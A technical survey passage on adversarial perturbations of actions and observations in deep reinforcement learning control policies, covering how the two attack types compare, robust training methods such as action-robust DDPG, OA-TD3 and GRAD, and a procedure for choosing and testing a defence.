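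A simpler method, the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, moves the command as far as possible from the one the victim would have given. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as one of four baselines. Qiaoben and colleagues construct a small grid world to show that large changes are not always harmful. The path to the worst outcome passes through a square where the victim's best move is also the adversary's best move, so an attack that always discourages the victim's best move misses that outcome. MAD is more useful for measuring how far false observations can move a victim's commands.

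### Experiments with both attacks

Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were early to attack both observations and actions in the same environments. Their continuous-control victims were DDPG policies for HalfCheetah and Hopper. They tried ten variants of observation attack, some with access to the victim's weights and some without, and limited the change in each observation to 0.005 or 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. To attack actions, they trained a single adversary network, with access to the weights, to minimise the victim's return. Both kinds of attack worked, and the action attack did more damage with the larger of its two limits.

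The experiment does not show whether action attacks or observation attacks are more dangerous. Xiao and colleagues give their observation limits as numbers but don't express the action limits as torques. The formula for training the action adversary adds the network's output to the victim's Q-value, not to its command, so the output cannot be converted into an ε. They plot the action results but don't tabulate them. They also put less effort into action attacks, using one method for these and a whole family of methods for observation attacks.

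Later tests of both channels used unoptimised disturbances. Glossop and colleagues found in 2022 that policies were more robust to disturbances of their actions than of their observations or dynamics. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' expectation, but the ranking depends on how large the experimenters make each disturbance, and doubling the noise on the actions alone could reverse it.

*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a cleaner procedure, which tests the same policy under both kinds of noise. The researchers trained each policy for 1 million steps, saved it, and then added Gaussian noise to its observations in one test and to its actions in another. They clipped the noisy actions to between −1 and 1 before execution. These tests suit their purpose of comparing training methods, but they can't show whether policies are more vulnerable to observation or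 action noise, because the two are measured in different units. Random noise also can't reveal a worst case.

The strongest recent attacks mostly target one channel. ARB4WM covers only observations. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) also attack only observations in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, although they credit Weng et al. (2020) with setting out observation and action manipulation as two threat models. Nie and colleagues attack actions. No study appears to have compared strong adversaries on both channels while matching their ability to alter the commands.

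### A fair comparison

Action and observation attacks need to be compared in two separate ways. Comparing attacks that change the commands by the same amount shows whether one channel gives an adversary more useful choices than the other. Comparing attacks that are equally plausible physically shows which channel is more dangerous on a particular machine.

To match the change in the commands, a tester can proceed as follows:

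1. Freeze the victim and train an observation adversary with a chosen η.
2. At every step of the attacked episodes, run the victim's network a second time on the true observation. Clip both outputs to the motor's range. The difference between them, as a fraction of half the range, is the realised action displacement.
3. Record the largest displacement of any motor and the average size of the displacement.
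4. Train an action adversary with ε equal to the largest displacement. Train another with a smaller ε, chosen so that its average realised shift equals the recorded average.
5. Give all the adversaries the same information, the same number of training steps and the same number of random seeds.
6. Compare the losses of return on new episodes with identical starting states.

The average displacement matters because an observation adversary may reach its maximum only rarely. Suppose it changes a command by up to 0.375 but by 0.08 on average. An action adversary that uses its full budget of ε = 0.375 at every step then changes commands nearly five times as much on average, so it would not be surprising if it did more harm.

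Two checks follow from the conversion argument if the victim is deterministic and has no memory. First, the tester can replay the observation attack as an action attack by adding the recorded displacements to the victim's true commands. With the same starting states and random seeds, the returns must agree, or there is a mistake in the code. Second, an action adversary allowed displacements as large as the observation attack's largest should do at least as much damage as the observation adversary, apart from chance. If it does less, it needs more training. If the two attacks match only in average displacement, either could do more damage.

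If the victim has memory, determining what it would have done undisturbed requires a second copy that receives the true observations throughout the episode. Feeding one true observation into the attacked copy would not be enough, because its memory already contains false readings.

To make the two attacks equally plausible, the tester sets each limit from measurements. Suppose the joint sensors are accurate to within 0.02 radians, the motors to within 5 percent of their half range, and the policy's commands change by up to 5 half ranges per radian. The sensor error can then change a command by 0.1, twice the motor error of 0.05, even though the sensor limit is the smaller number. Each sensor should have its own limit. Zhang, Duan and colleagues attacked a four-wheeled robot that had to avoid hazards. With the same total budget, perturbations spread evenly over its readings caused only small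 deviations, while those concentrated on the forward direction made it run into hazards.

The false readings should also be consistent with one another. In Walker2d, changing the error in a joint angle from +0.075 to −0.075 radians in one step of 0.008 seconds implies an extra speed of almost 19 radians per second, which the robot's velocity reading would contradict. Limiting how quickly the errors can change prevents such jumps, and a similar limit on the torque errors keeps the comparison fair.

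For cameras, a small limit on each pixel can be much too strict. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that changing every pixel by up to 15 levels out of 255 adds visible noise to a driving scene but leaves the pedestrians where they were. Their attack instead generates a new, realistic image without the pedestrians. They require the image to follow plausibly from what the victim has already observed, so that a detector that looks at past images would not flag it. In several environments, the attack cut the victim's reward by more than half.

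A car deceived in this way might accelerate fully when it should brake fully, which is the largest possible displacement. If such an attack is realistic for the machine, observation attacks may appear far more dangerous under the plausibility match, even if action attacks appear more dangerous under the other match. Reporting only one of the two results can therefore mislead readers.

Testers should base a security test on the intruder's access rather than on the size of ordinary errors. Xiao and colleagues mention malicious software in the program that processes camera images, tampering with wireless transmissions, and malicious hardware in an actuator.

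### Whether robustness transfers

The conversion guarantees that if a deterministic policy without memory withstands every action attack of size ε, it also withstands every observation attack of size ε/L. With ε = 0.2 and L = 5, that covers sensor errors up to 0.04. The guarantee is hard to use because tests may miss the strongest attack and L is difficult to calculate for a neural network. A rough upper estimate of L = 100 would reduce the covered sensor error to 0.002. Training against action attacks could also make a policy steeper, so that it tolerates larger torque errors but smaller sensor errors than before.

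Robustness to observation attacks does not guarantee robustness to action attacks. A policy can become robust to false observations by responding less to all observations, including true ones, which may leave it too sluggish to correct a disturbed torque.

Indirect experimental evidence suggests a conflict between resisting action attacks and resisting observation attacks. Lee and colleagues report that their victim policies, whose actions were often saturated, resisted action attacks, and they contrast this with Russo and Proutiere's finding that smooth policies resist observation attacks better. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* also describes defences that keep the policy's output consistent when the observation changes slightly. A bang-bang policy jumps from one action limit to the other at its switching points, so it may be more resistant to action attacks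 but less resistant to observation attacks.

But these results come from different victims on different tasks, and neither team attacked both the actions and the observations of the same victims. Seyde and colleagues tested policies with noisy sensors and found no clear disadvantage for bang-bang policies, but the noise was not adversarial. A conflict between the two kinds of robustness is therefore plausible but unproven.

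Liang and colleagues tested a game-theoretic defence on both types of attack. Good results on both would show that a method can be useful for either, but not that training against one protects against the other. To test that, researchers would have to train policies against action attacks only, attack their observations with newly trained adversaries, and then repeat the experiment with the attack types swapped. Measuring how far a fixed sensor error moves the policy's commands before and after training would show whether any gain came from a smoother policy or from better recovery.

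## Training policies to withstand action attacks

Robust training prepares a policy for wrong torques while it is still learning. Its goal is the policy that does best against its own worst adversary:

max over π of min over ν of E[Σ γᵗ · r_t], with every shift limited to ε

Here π is the policy and ν is the adversary's rule for choosing shifts. Solving the inner minimum means finding the adversary's best response, which can take several training runs for a single frozen victim. The policy keeps changing during robust training, and each change may call for a different best response, so solving the inner problem exactly every time would take far too long. Practical methods instead use random noise, one adversary that trains alongside the policy, a population of adversaries, or a critic that estimates the worst case, and the policy learns to resist only the attacks that the chosen substitute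 finds.

### Random noise

The simplest method replaces the worst shift with a random one:

1. The policy chooses an intended action.
2. The code adds a random shift of up to ε, clips the sum and executes it.
3. The learning algorithm updates the policy from the resulting rewards as usual.

For algorithms that reuse old transitions, such as TD3, the effect of training with perturbed actions depends on which action the code stores. If it stores the executed action, the critic learns what that action does in an undisturbed environment, and the perturbations serve only as exploration. If it stores the intended action, the critic averages over the perturbations, so training favors actions that tolerate them.

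Training with noise is a stronger baseline than it looks, but its benefit isn't reliable. In tests by Nie and colleagues, noise-trained TD3 policies for Ant had a return of 2,130 under the strongest attack, compared with 719 for ordinary ones. On HalfCheetah, noise training raised the nominal return from 9,745 to 11,167 but barely changed the return under the strongest attack (2,902, compared with 2,941). With PPO on Walker2d, the attacked return was lower after noise training (899, compared with 1,319), though the difference is only about one standard error.

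### The best policy in each game

Tessler and colleagues proved that the best kind of policy against an adversary differs between their two models. In the PR-MDP, where the adversary sometimes takes over completely, there is always an optimal deterministic policy. The game also has strong duality, meaning that its value is the same whichever player commits first. In the NR-MDP, where the machine executes a weighted average of the policy's action and the adversary's, the best policy may have to be random, and the value can depend on which player commits first.

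The counterexample has one state, commands from −1 to 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed command. The policy therefore earns more from a large command in either direction, and the adversary tries to bring the executed command close to zero. With α = 0.1, if the policy always commands 1 and the adversary always chooses −1, the machine executes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, for a reward of 0.64. If the policy instead tosses a coin to choose between 1 and −1, the adversary can't predict which command it has to oppose. The average reward is then 0.81 + 0.01b², where *b* is the adversary's action, so the adversary's best choice is b = 0, and the policy gets 0.81.

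The same calculation works for the PR-MDP with α = 0.1 and for an additive attack with clipping and ε = 0.2:

| Game | Fixed policy, adversary responds | Fixed adversary, policy responds | Policy tosses a coin between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NR-MDP | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| PR-MDP | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Additive, with clip | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The PR-MDP is simpler because each executed action comes entirely from one player. The expected return from a state is (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · Q(s, b), where *a* is the policy's action and *b* is the adversary's. The two actions appear in separate terms, so the best *a* doesn't depend on *b* at that step. Because the critic gives a low value to states in which a takeover would be disastrous, an optimal PR-MDP policy avoids those states rather than hedging its current action.

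The coin toss helps only against an adversary that cannot see its outcome. An adversary that can see it limits the reward to 0.64 in both the NR-MDP and the additive game. Algorithms such as DDPG and TD3 search only among deterministic policies, so they may miss the best policy against an adversary that cannot see the outcome. It is unclear how much this reduces reward on a walking robot.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues built on the PR-MDP's structure to study policy execution uncertainty. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, they gave an algorithm whose sample complexity is minimax optimal, meaning that no other method needs substantially fewer samples in the worst case. The guarantee does not cover neural networks that output real-valued torques.

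### Training a policy and an adversary together

For the PR-MDP, Tessler and colleagues alternate between finding the best policy against the current adversary and moving the adversary a fraction η of the way towards its most harmful reply. Each round multiplies the remaining distance from the game's value by at most 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.1 may take about ten times as many rounds as η = 1, but it is probably less sensitive to estimation errors.

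Their practical version, action-robust DDPG, replaces exact solutions with three networks: a policy μ, an adversary μ̄ and a critic Q. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The code combines the two players' actions according to the chosen model, adds exploration noise, executes the result and stores the transition.
2. The critic learns the return that the two players produce together. In the NR-MDP its target is r + γ · Q(s′, (1 − α)μ(s′) + αμ̄(s′)). In the PR-MDP it is r + γ · [(1 − α) · Q(s′, μ(s′)) + α · Q(s′, μ̄(s′))].
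3. The policy takes a gradient step that raises the critic's estimate.
4. After N updates of the policy, the adversary takes one step that lowers the estimate.

Tessler and colleagues tried α = 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 on Hopper, with several values of N and three kinds of exploration. They trained five seeds per setting and scored each final policy on 100 episodes with body masses not used in training. PR-MDP training worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. NR-MDP training showed no clear pattern, and small changes in the settings could radically alter the result. They chose α = 0.1 for both, with ten policy updates per adversary update for the PR-MDP and one for the NR-MDP, and kept these settings for all other tasks.

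In most tasks, both methods beat ordinary DDPG even without disturbance. On InvertedPendulum, where a cart has to balance a pole, PR-MDP training did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest two explanations: settings chosen on Hopper may not suit a pendulum, and an adversary with too much control can prevent the policy from learning to balance.

An experiment with a stronger adversary supports the second explanation. Strong duality implies that it should not matter which player in the PR-MDP updates more often, but giving the adversary more updates lowered performance. The policy also received fewer updates, so the adversary's strength may not be the only cause.

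None of these tests used an adversary trained against the finished policy. Tessler and colleagues changed the masses and replaced some commands with random ones. Their tests showed that the policies tolerated those changes, but not that they would withstand the worst case.

Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) took a more direct approach in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*. They started with a policy that performed well but was vulnerable to action perturbations, and showed that adversarial training could make it resist similar ones. The limit to similar perturbations is important because an attacker can look for a perturbation that the training left out.

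### Training with a worst-case critic

Nie and colleagues dispense with the adversary network. They train the policy with the worst-case critic described earlier, Q_adv, which estimates the return under a continuing attack. An ordinary critic alongside it estimates the nominal return. In OA-TD3, one round goes as follows:

1. The policy acts with ordinary exploration noise and no attack, and the code stores the transition.
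2. The ordinary critics update as in standard TD3.
3. A gradient search finds the shift δ that minimises Q_adv at the next state, and Q_adv moves towards r + γ · Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ).
4. At every second step, the policy moves in a direction that raises ω · Q(s, μ(s)) + (1 − ω) · Q_adv(s, μ(s) + δ*), where δ* is the most harmful shift the search finds in the current state.

The weight ω balances nominal return against robustness. Setting ω = 1 gives ordinary training, while at ω = 0 training accounts for only the worst case. Nie and colleagues chose values between 0.4 and 0.6 for each task. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, a value around 0.6 worked better against weak attacks such as noise, and one around 0.4 worked better against strong attacks.

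The two critics sometimes call for opposite changes to the policy. If their gradients g and h have a negative dot product, the code removes from each the part that opposes the other:

g′ = g − (g · h / |h|²) · h

and likewise for h. Suppose that g = (2, 0) and h = (−1, 1). Their plain average is (0.5, 0.5), which is perpendicular to h, so a small step in that direction does nothing for robustness. After projection the gradients are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their average, (0.5, 1), improves both objectives. For small steps, the projected update never makes either objective worse.

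OA-PPO works differently because PPO updates a policy from advantages, which measure how much better an action was than the policy's average in that state. Nie and colleagues replace the advantage A with ωA + (1 − ω) · Q_adv(s, a + δ*). Advantages average about zero, while Q_adv can be in the hundreds and varies from state to state. A reimplementation should probably subtract each state's average from Q_adv, or that variation will add noise to the updates.

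OA-TD3 never attacks the robot during training, so Q_adv must estimate the effects of a sustained attack from undisturbed motion. Tessler and colleagues had tested the same idea by letting the policy act alone while both the policy and the adversary kept learning. Most of the benefit remained in the NR-MDP, but in the PR-MDP the adversary also had to act during training. Bounded shifts resemble the NR-MDP more closely, which supports Nie and colleagues' choice to train without attacks.

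They also prove that exact updates converge to the best robust policy. One line of the proof swaps the maximum over the policy's action with the minimum over the shift. This swap is not valid in general, and the squared-command game is a counterexample. Keeping the original order appears to repair the proof.

### How much return the defence saves

The table gives average returns without an attack and under the strongest attack Nie and colleagues used, a search with a newly trained worst-case critic. The last column shows what share of its nominal return the defended policy still loses.

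| Algorithm and task | Nominal, plain | Nominal, defended | Attacked, plain | Attacked, defended | Still lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Ant | 2,964 | 3,135 | −114 | 523 | 83% |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,324 | 4,705 | 1,319 | 1,936 | 59% |
| PPO, Hopper | 3,180 | 3,413 | 1,473 | 2,575 | 25% |
| TD3, Ant | 5,548 | 6,228 | 719 | 2,853 | 54% |
| TD3, Walker2d | 3,953 | 4,725 | 740 | 1,172 | 75% |
| TD3, Hopper | 3,155 | 3,618 | 621 | 914 | 75% |
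| TD3, HalfCheetah | 9,745 | 12,088 | 2,941 | 3,228 | 73% |

The defended policies have the higher average in every row, but only PPO on Hopper keeps well over half of its return. If the averages are independent, the gain under attack is more than three standard errors for TD3 on Ant and PPO on Hopper, about two for PPO on Ant and TD3 on Hopper, and about one or less in the other three cases.

The defence does much better against weaker attacks. On Walker2d with TD3, defended policies scored 4,006 points under an attack with an ordinary critic, while plain ones scored 1,938. Under random corner shifts at ε = 0.4, defended policies scored 4,079 and plain ones 1,508. A developer who expects large actuator errors but no deliberate attack would therefore benefit more than the table suggests.

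The worst-case critic seems to matter. When Nie and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary critic in OA-PPO, Hopper's return under the strongest attack fell from 2,575 to 1,852. With TD3, leaving out the gradient projection lowered Ant's return under attack from 2,853 to 2,127, no better than the 2,130 from noise training. Even the full method's lead over noise training on Ant is only about 1.2 standard errors.

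The defence also makes training slower. For the same number of steps on Walker2d, OA-PPO took 3.05 hours compared with 1.60 for PPO, and OA-TD3 took 5.41 hours compared with 1.87 for TD3. Most of the extra time goes into the gradient search for shifts.

### Conflicting evidence on nominal return

Tessler and colleagues reported that their methods usually improved performance without disturbances. In the later comparison by Nie and colleagues, the same methods did badly:

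| Task | Nominal, plain TD3 | Nominal, PR/NR-MDP | Attacked, plain TD3 | Attacked, PR/NR-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 | 705 | 719 | 56 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 | 1,461 | 2,941 | 676 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 | 2,616 | 740 | 1,070 |
| Hopper | 3,155 | 2,865 | 621 | 806 |

Tuning probably explains part of the difference. Nie and colleagues ran the older methods with the settings recommended in the original paper, which came from experiments on Hopper, but tuned ε and ω of their own method for each task. The older methods come closest to TD3's nominal return on Hopper, as we would expect if tuning mattered.

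The base algorithm also affects the scores. Tessler and colleagues compared action-robust DDPG with plain DDPG. TD3, a later algorithm that corrects DDPG's tendency to overestimate returns, usually scores far higher on Ant. If the 705 came from a DDPG implementation, much of the gap to 5,548 is unrelated to robustness. A plain DDPG row in the table would have shown how much.

The choice of scores was fair to the older methods. Nie and colleagues ran both and reported the higher score for each task and attack, so neither exceeded 705 on Ant. However, at α = 0.1, the NR-MDP training adversary could shift mid-range commands less than the later attacks apparently could. This mismatch in strength could have lowered the scores under attack but not the nominal scores.

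*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* reports that NR-MDP training can lower the nominal return. In tests on three tasks, a weak adversary (α = 0.01) left the nominal return roughly unchanged, while a strong one (α = 0.2) reduced it markedly on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Between these values, the nominal return generally fell as α rose, though not steadily.

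Robust training can either raise or lower nominal return. A robust policy can never have a higher nominal return than the best possible policy, so if robust training raises the nominal return, ordinary training had not reached the optimum. Other ways of improving exploration might then have helped as much. Tessler and colleagues found that PR-MDP training beat DDPG even without added exploration noise, because the adversary's interventions took the robot to new states. A stronger base algorithm may benefit less from this, and the nominal return lost by preparing for the worst case then becomes visible.

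The same caution applies to OA-TD3's nominal gains. OA-TD3 used nearly three times as much computing time as TD3, and its settings were tuned for each task, while TD3 used default settings in most tasks.

### A population of adversaries

A policy trained against a single adversary can lose its resistance to old attacks as it adapts to new ones. For example, it may learn to resist pushes to the left, then lose that ability while adapting to an adversary that has switched to pushing right. Vinitsky and colleagues addressed this in 2020 by training several adversaries and drawing one at random for each training episode.

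Liang and colleagues choose the mixture by game theory. Their method, GRAD, keeps a growing collection of policies and another of adversaries:

1. The code plays every policy against every adversary and records the average returns in a table.
2. It computes an equilibrium of this table, which gives each policy and each adversary a probability.
3. A new policy trains with PPO against adversaries drawn with these probabilities, then joins the collection.
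4. A new adversary trains against policies drawn in the same way, with the negated reward, and joins the other collection.
5. The code fills in the missing entries of the table and repeats the process from step 2.

Suppose, with invented returns, that the table has two policies and two adversaries:

| | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Policy B | 1,500 | 2,500 |

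Policy A is guaranteed only 1,000 points and Policy B only 1,500, but using A in a third of the episodes and B in the rest gives an average of 2,000 against either adversary. At equilibrium each adversary has probability one half, so the next policy trains against both equally. GRAD produces a random mixture of policies, which suits games in which a deterministic policy is not optimal. But the guarantee assumes that the adversary does not know which policy is running, and an attacker who watches the robot for a second or two might be able to tell.

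Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid with newly trained adversaries. They trained ten seeds and reported the one with median robustness. For action attacks, they trained GRAD against a temporally coupled adversary, whose perturbations can change only gradually. On Humanoid, GRAD outperformed the other defences, including PR-MDP and NR-MDP training, by 17 percent under standard attacks and 40 percent under temporally coupled ones. It was also more robust than they were to random replacement of up to a fifth of its actions, although it had not been trained on such replacements.

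A separate version of GRAD, trained against observation attacks, had an average return 45 percent higher than the strongest alternative under coupled attacks. Another version, trained against simultaneous attacks on observations and actions, beat the alternatives by at least 10 percent under coupled attacks.

The observation and mixed comparisons each included a baseline that had also trained against coupled attacks. But the PR-MDP and NR-MDP baselines were built for a different kind of disturbance, so part of GRAD's 40 percent advantage may come from having trained against the type of attack used in the test. Its 17 percent advantage under standard attacks is better evidence that the method generalises.

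The proof that GRAD converges to an approximate equilibrium covers only tasks of limited length with a fixed number of discrete actions, so it does not apply to real-valued torques. The method can also take many rounds, each with two training runs, and the number of rounds grows exponentially in the worst case.

### How strong the training adversary should be

If ε is too large, the policy can't learn. In the one-motor system with ε = 0.2, good and bad controllers both fail from x = 4.5, so the policy learns little from failing there. An untrained policy gets into such states more often than a trained one, so a strong adversary does the most harm at the start of training. A sensible precaution is to begin with ε = 0 and raise it to the target over the first part of training.

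Training with too small an ε leaves the policy unprepared for attacks. Nie and colleagues trained OA-TD3 policies for Walker2d at different values of ε and attacked them all at ε = 0.2. Training values between 0.20 and 0.25 worked best, with those near 0.20 better against noise and those near 0.25 better against critic-based attacks. Training at an ε slightly above the attack's may help because the quick search used in training finds weaker perturbations than a thorough attack does. These results come from one task, so they are only a starting point for tuning.

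Other methods adjust the strength automatically. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* changes the mixing weight after comparing *d*, the current distance between the policy's and the adversary's actions, with its moving average d̄:

new ε = old ε + c · sgn(d̄ − d) · σ(|d̄ − d|)

The constant c sets the size of the changes. As written, the formula raises ε when the two actions are closer than average, which is the opposite of the description in the paper's text. The formula may still be useful, because putting a larger weight on a smaller difference keeps the actual shift roughly steady, but users should check which version the code implements.

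The paper reports that policies trained this way with SAC outperformed plain SAC when the robot's physical parameters changed. Its motivating experiment with fixed strengths measures return relative to the return at normal mass, which can make a weak policy look better than it is. For example, a policy that falls from 2,000 to 1,800 points keeps 90 percent of its return, while one that falls from 3,000 to 2,100 keeps only 70 percent but still scores higher.

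*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the attack's strength so that the policy can still achieve a set share of the return. This directly addresses the problem of hopeless states. Its experiments so far cover only attacks on observations, so its value against action attacks is untested.

### Choosing and checking a defence

Whether a defence is worth a lower nominal return depends on how often attacks or large errors occur. If a defence lowers the return by C points in normal episodes and raises it by S points in attacked ones, it raises the average return when the share of attacked episodes exceeds C/(C + S). On Ant, noise training lowered TD3's return by 218 points in normal episodes and raised it by 1,411 in attacked ones, so it raises the average if more than 13 percent of episodes are under attack. On Walker2d, the PR/NR-MDP row above shows a loss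 of 1,337 and a gain of 330, for a threshold of 80 percent. If a fall would injure someone or destroy the robot, defences should be judged by their worst result rather than their average.

A developer can then proceed as follows:

1. Train a plain policy and a noise-trained one with the intended base algorithm. Give every candidate the same number of seeds and the same effort in tuning.
2. Match the training game to the threat. Intermittent loss of control suggests the PR-MDP. For bounded torque errors, start with a worst-case critic, and add a population of adversaries if there is enough computing time.
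3. Start with a training ε equal to the largest expected error, try values up to about a quarter higher, and raise ε gradually during training.
4. Clip the policy's output before adding the shift, in training as well as in testing, so that the policy cannot learn to cancel the attack by overshooting.
5. Choose ω, α and ε using one set of attacks and episodes, then freeze the policies.
6. Train new attacks against every frozen policy, including the plain one, with at least one kind of attack that the defence did not use. For OA-TD3 this means separately trained PPO and SAC adversaries, and for a policy that trained with an adversary network it means a worst-case critic.
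7. If the policy is random, run the attack once with access to the sampled action and once without. For a mixture such as GRAD's, also test an adversary that knows which policy is running.
8. Score each policy by the earlier measuring protocol at ε = 0, at the target and at one and a half times the target.
9. Discard any policy whose nominal return is too low for the job, and choose the one with the highest worst-case return at the target ε. If its lead over the noise-trained policy is within the standard error, use the noise-trained policy, which is cheaper to retrain when the robot changes.
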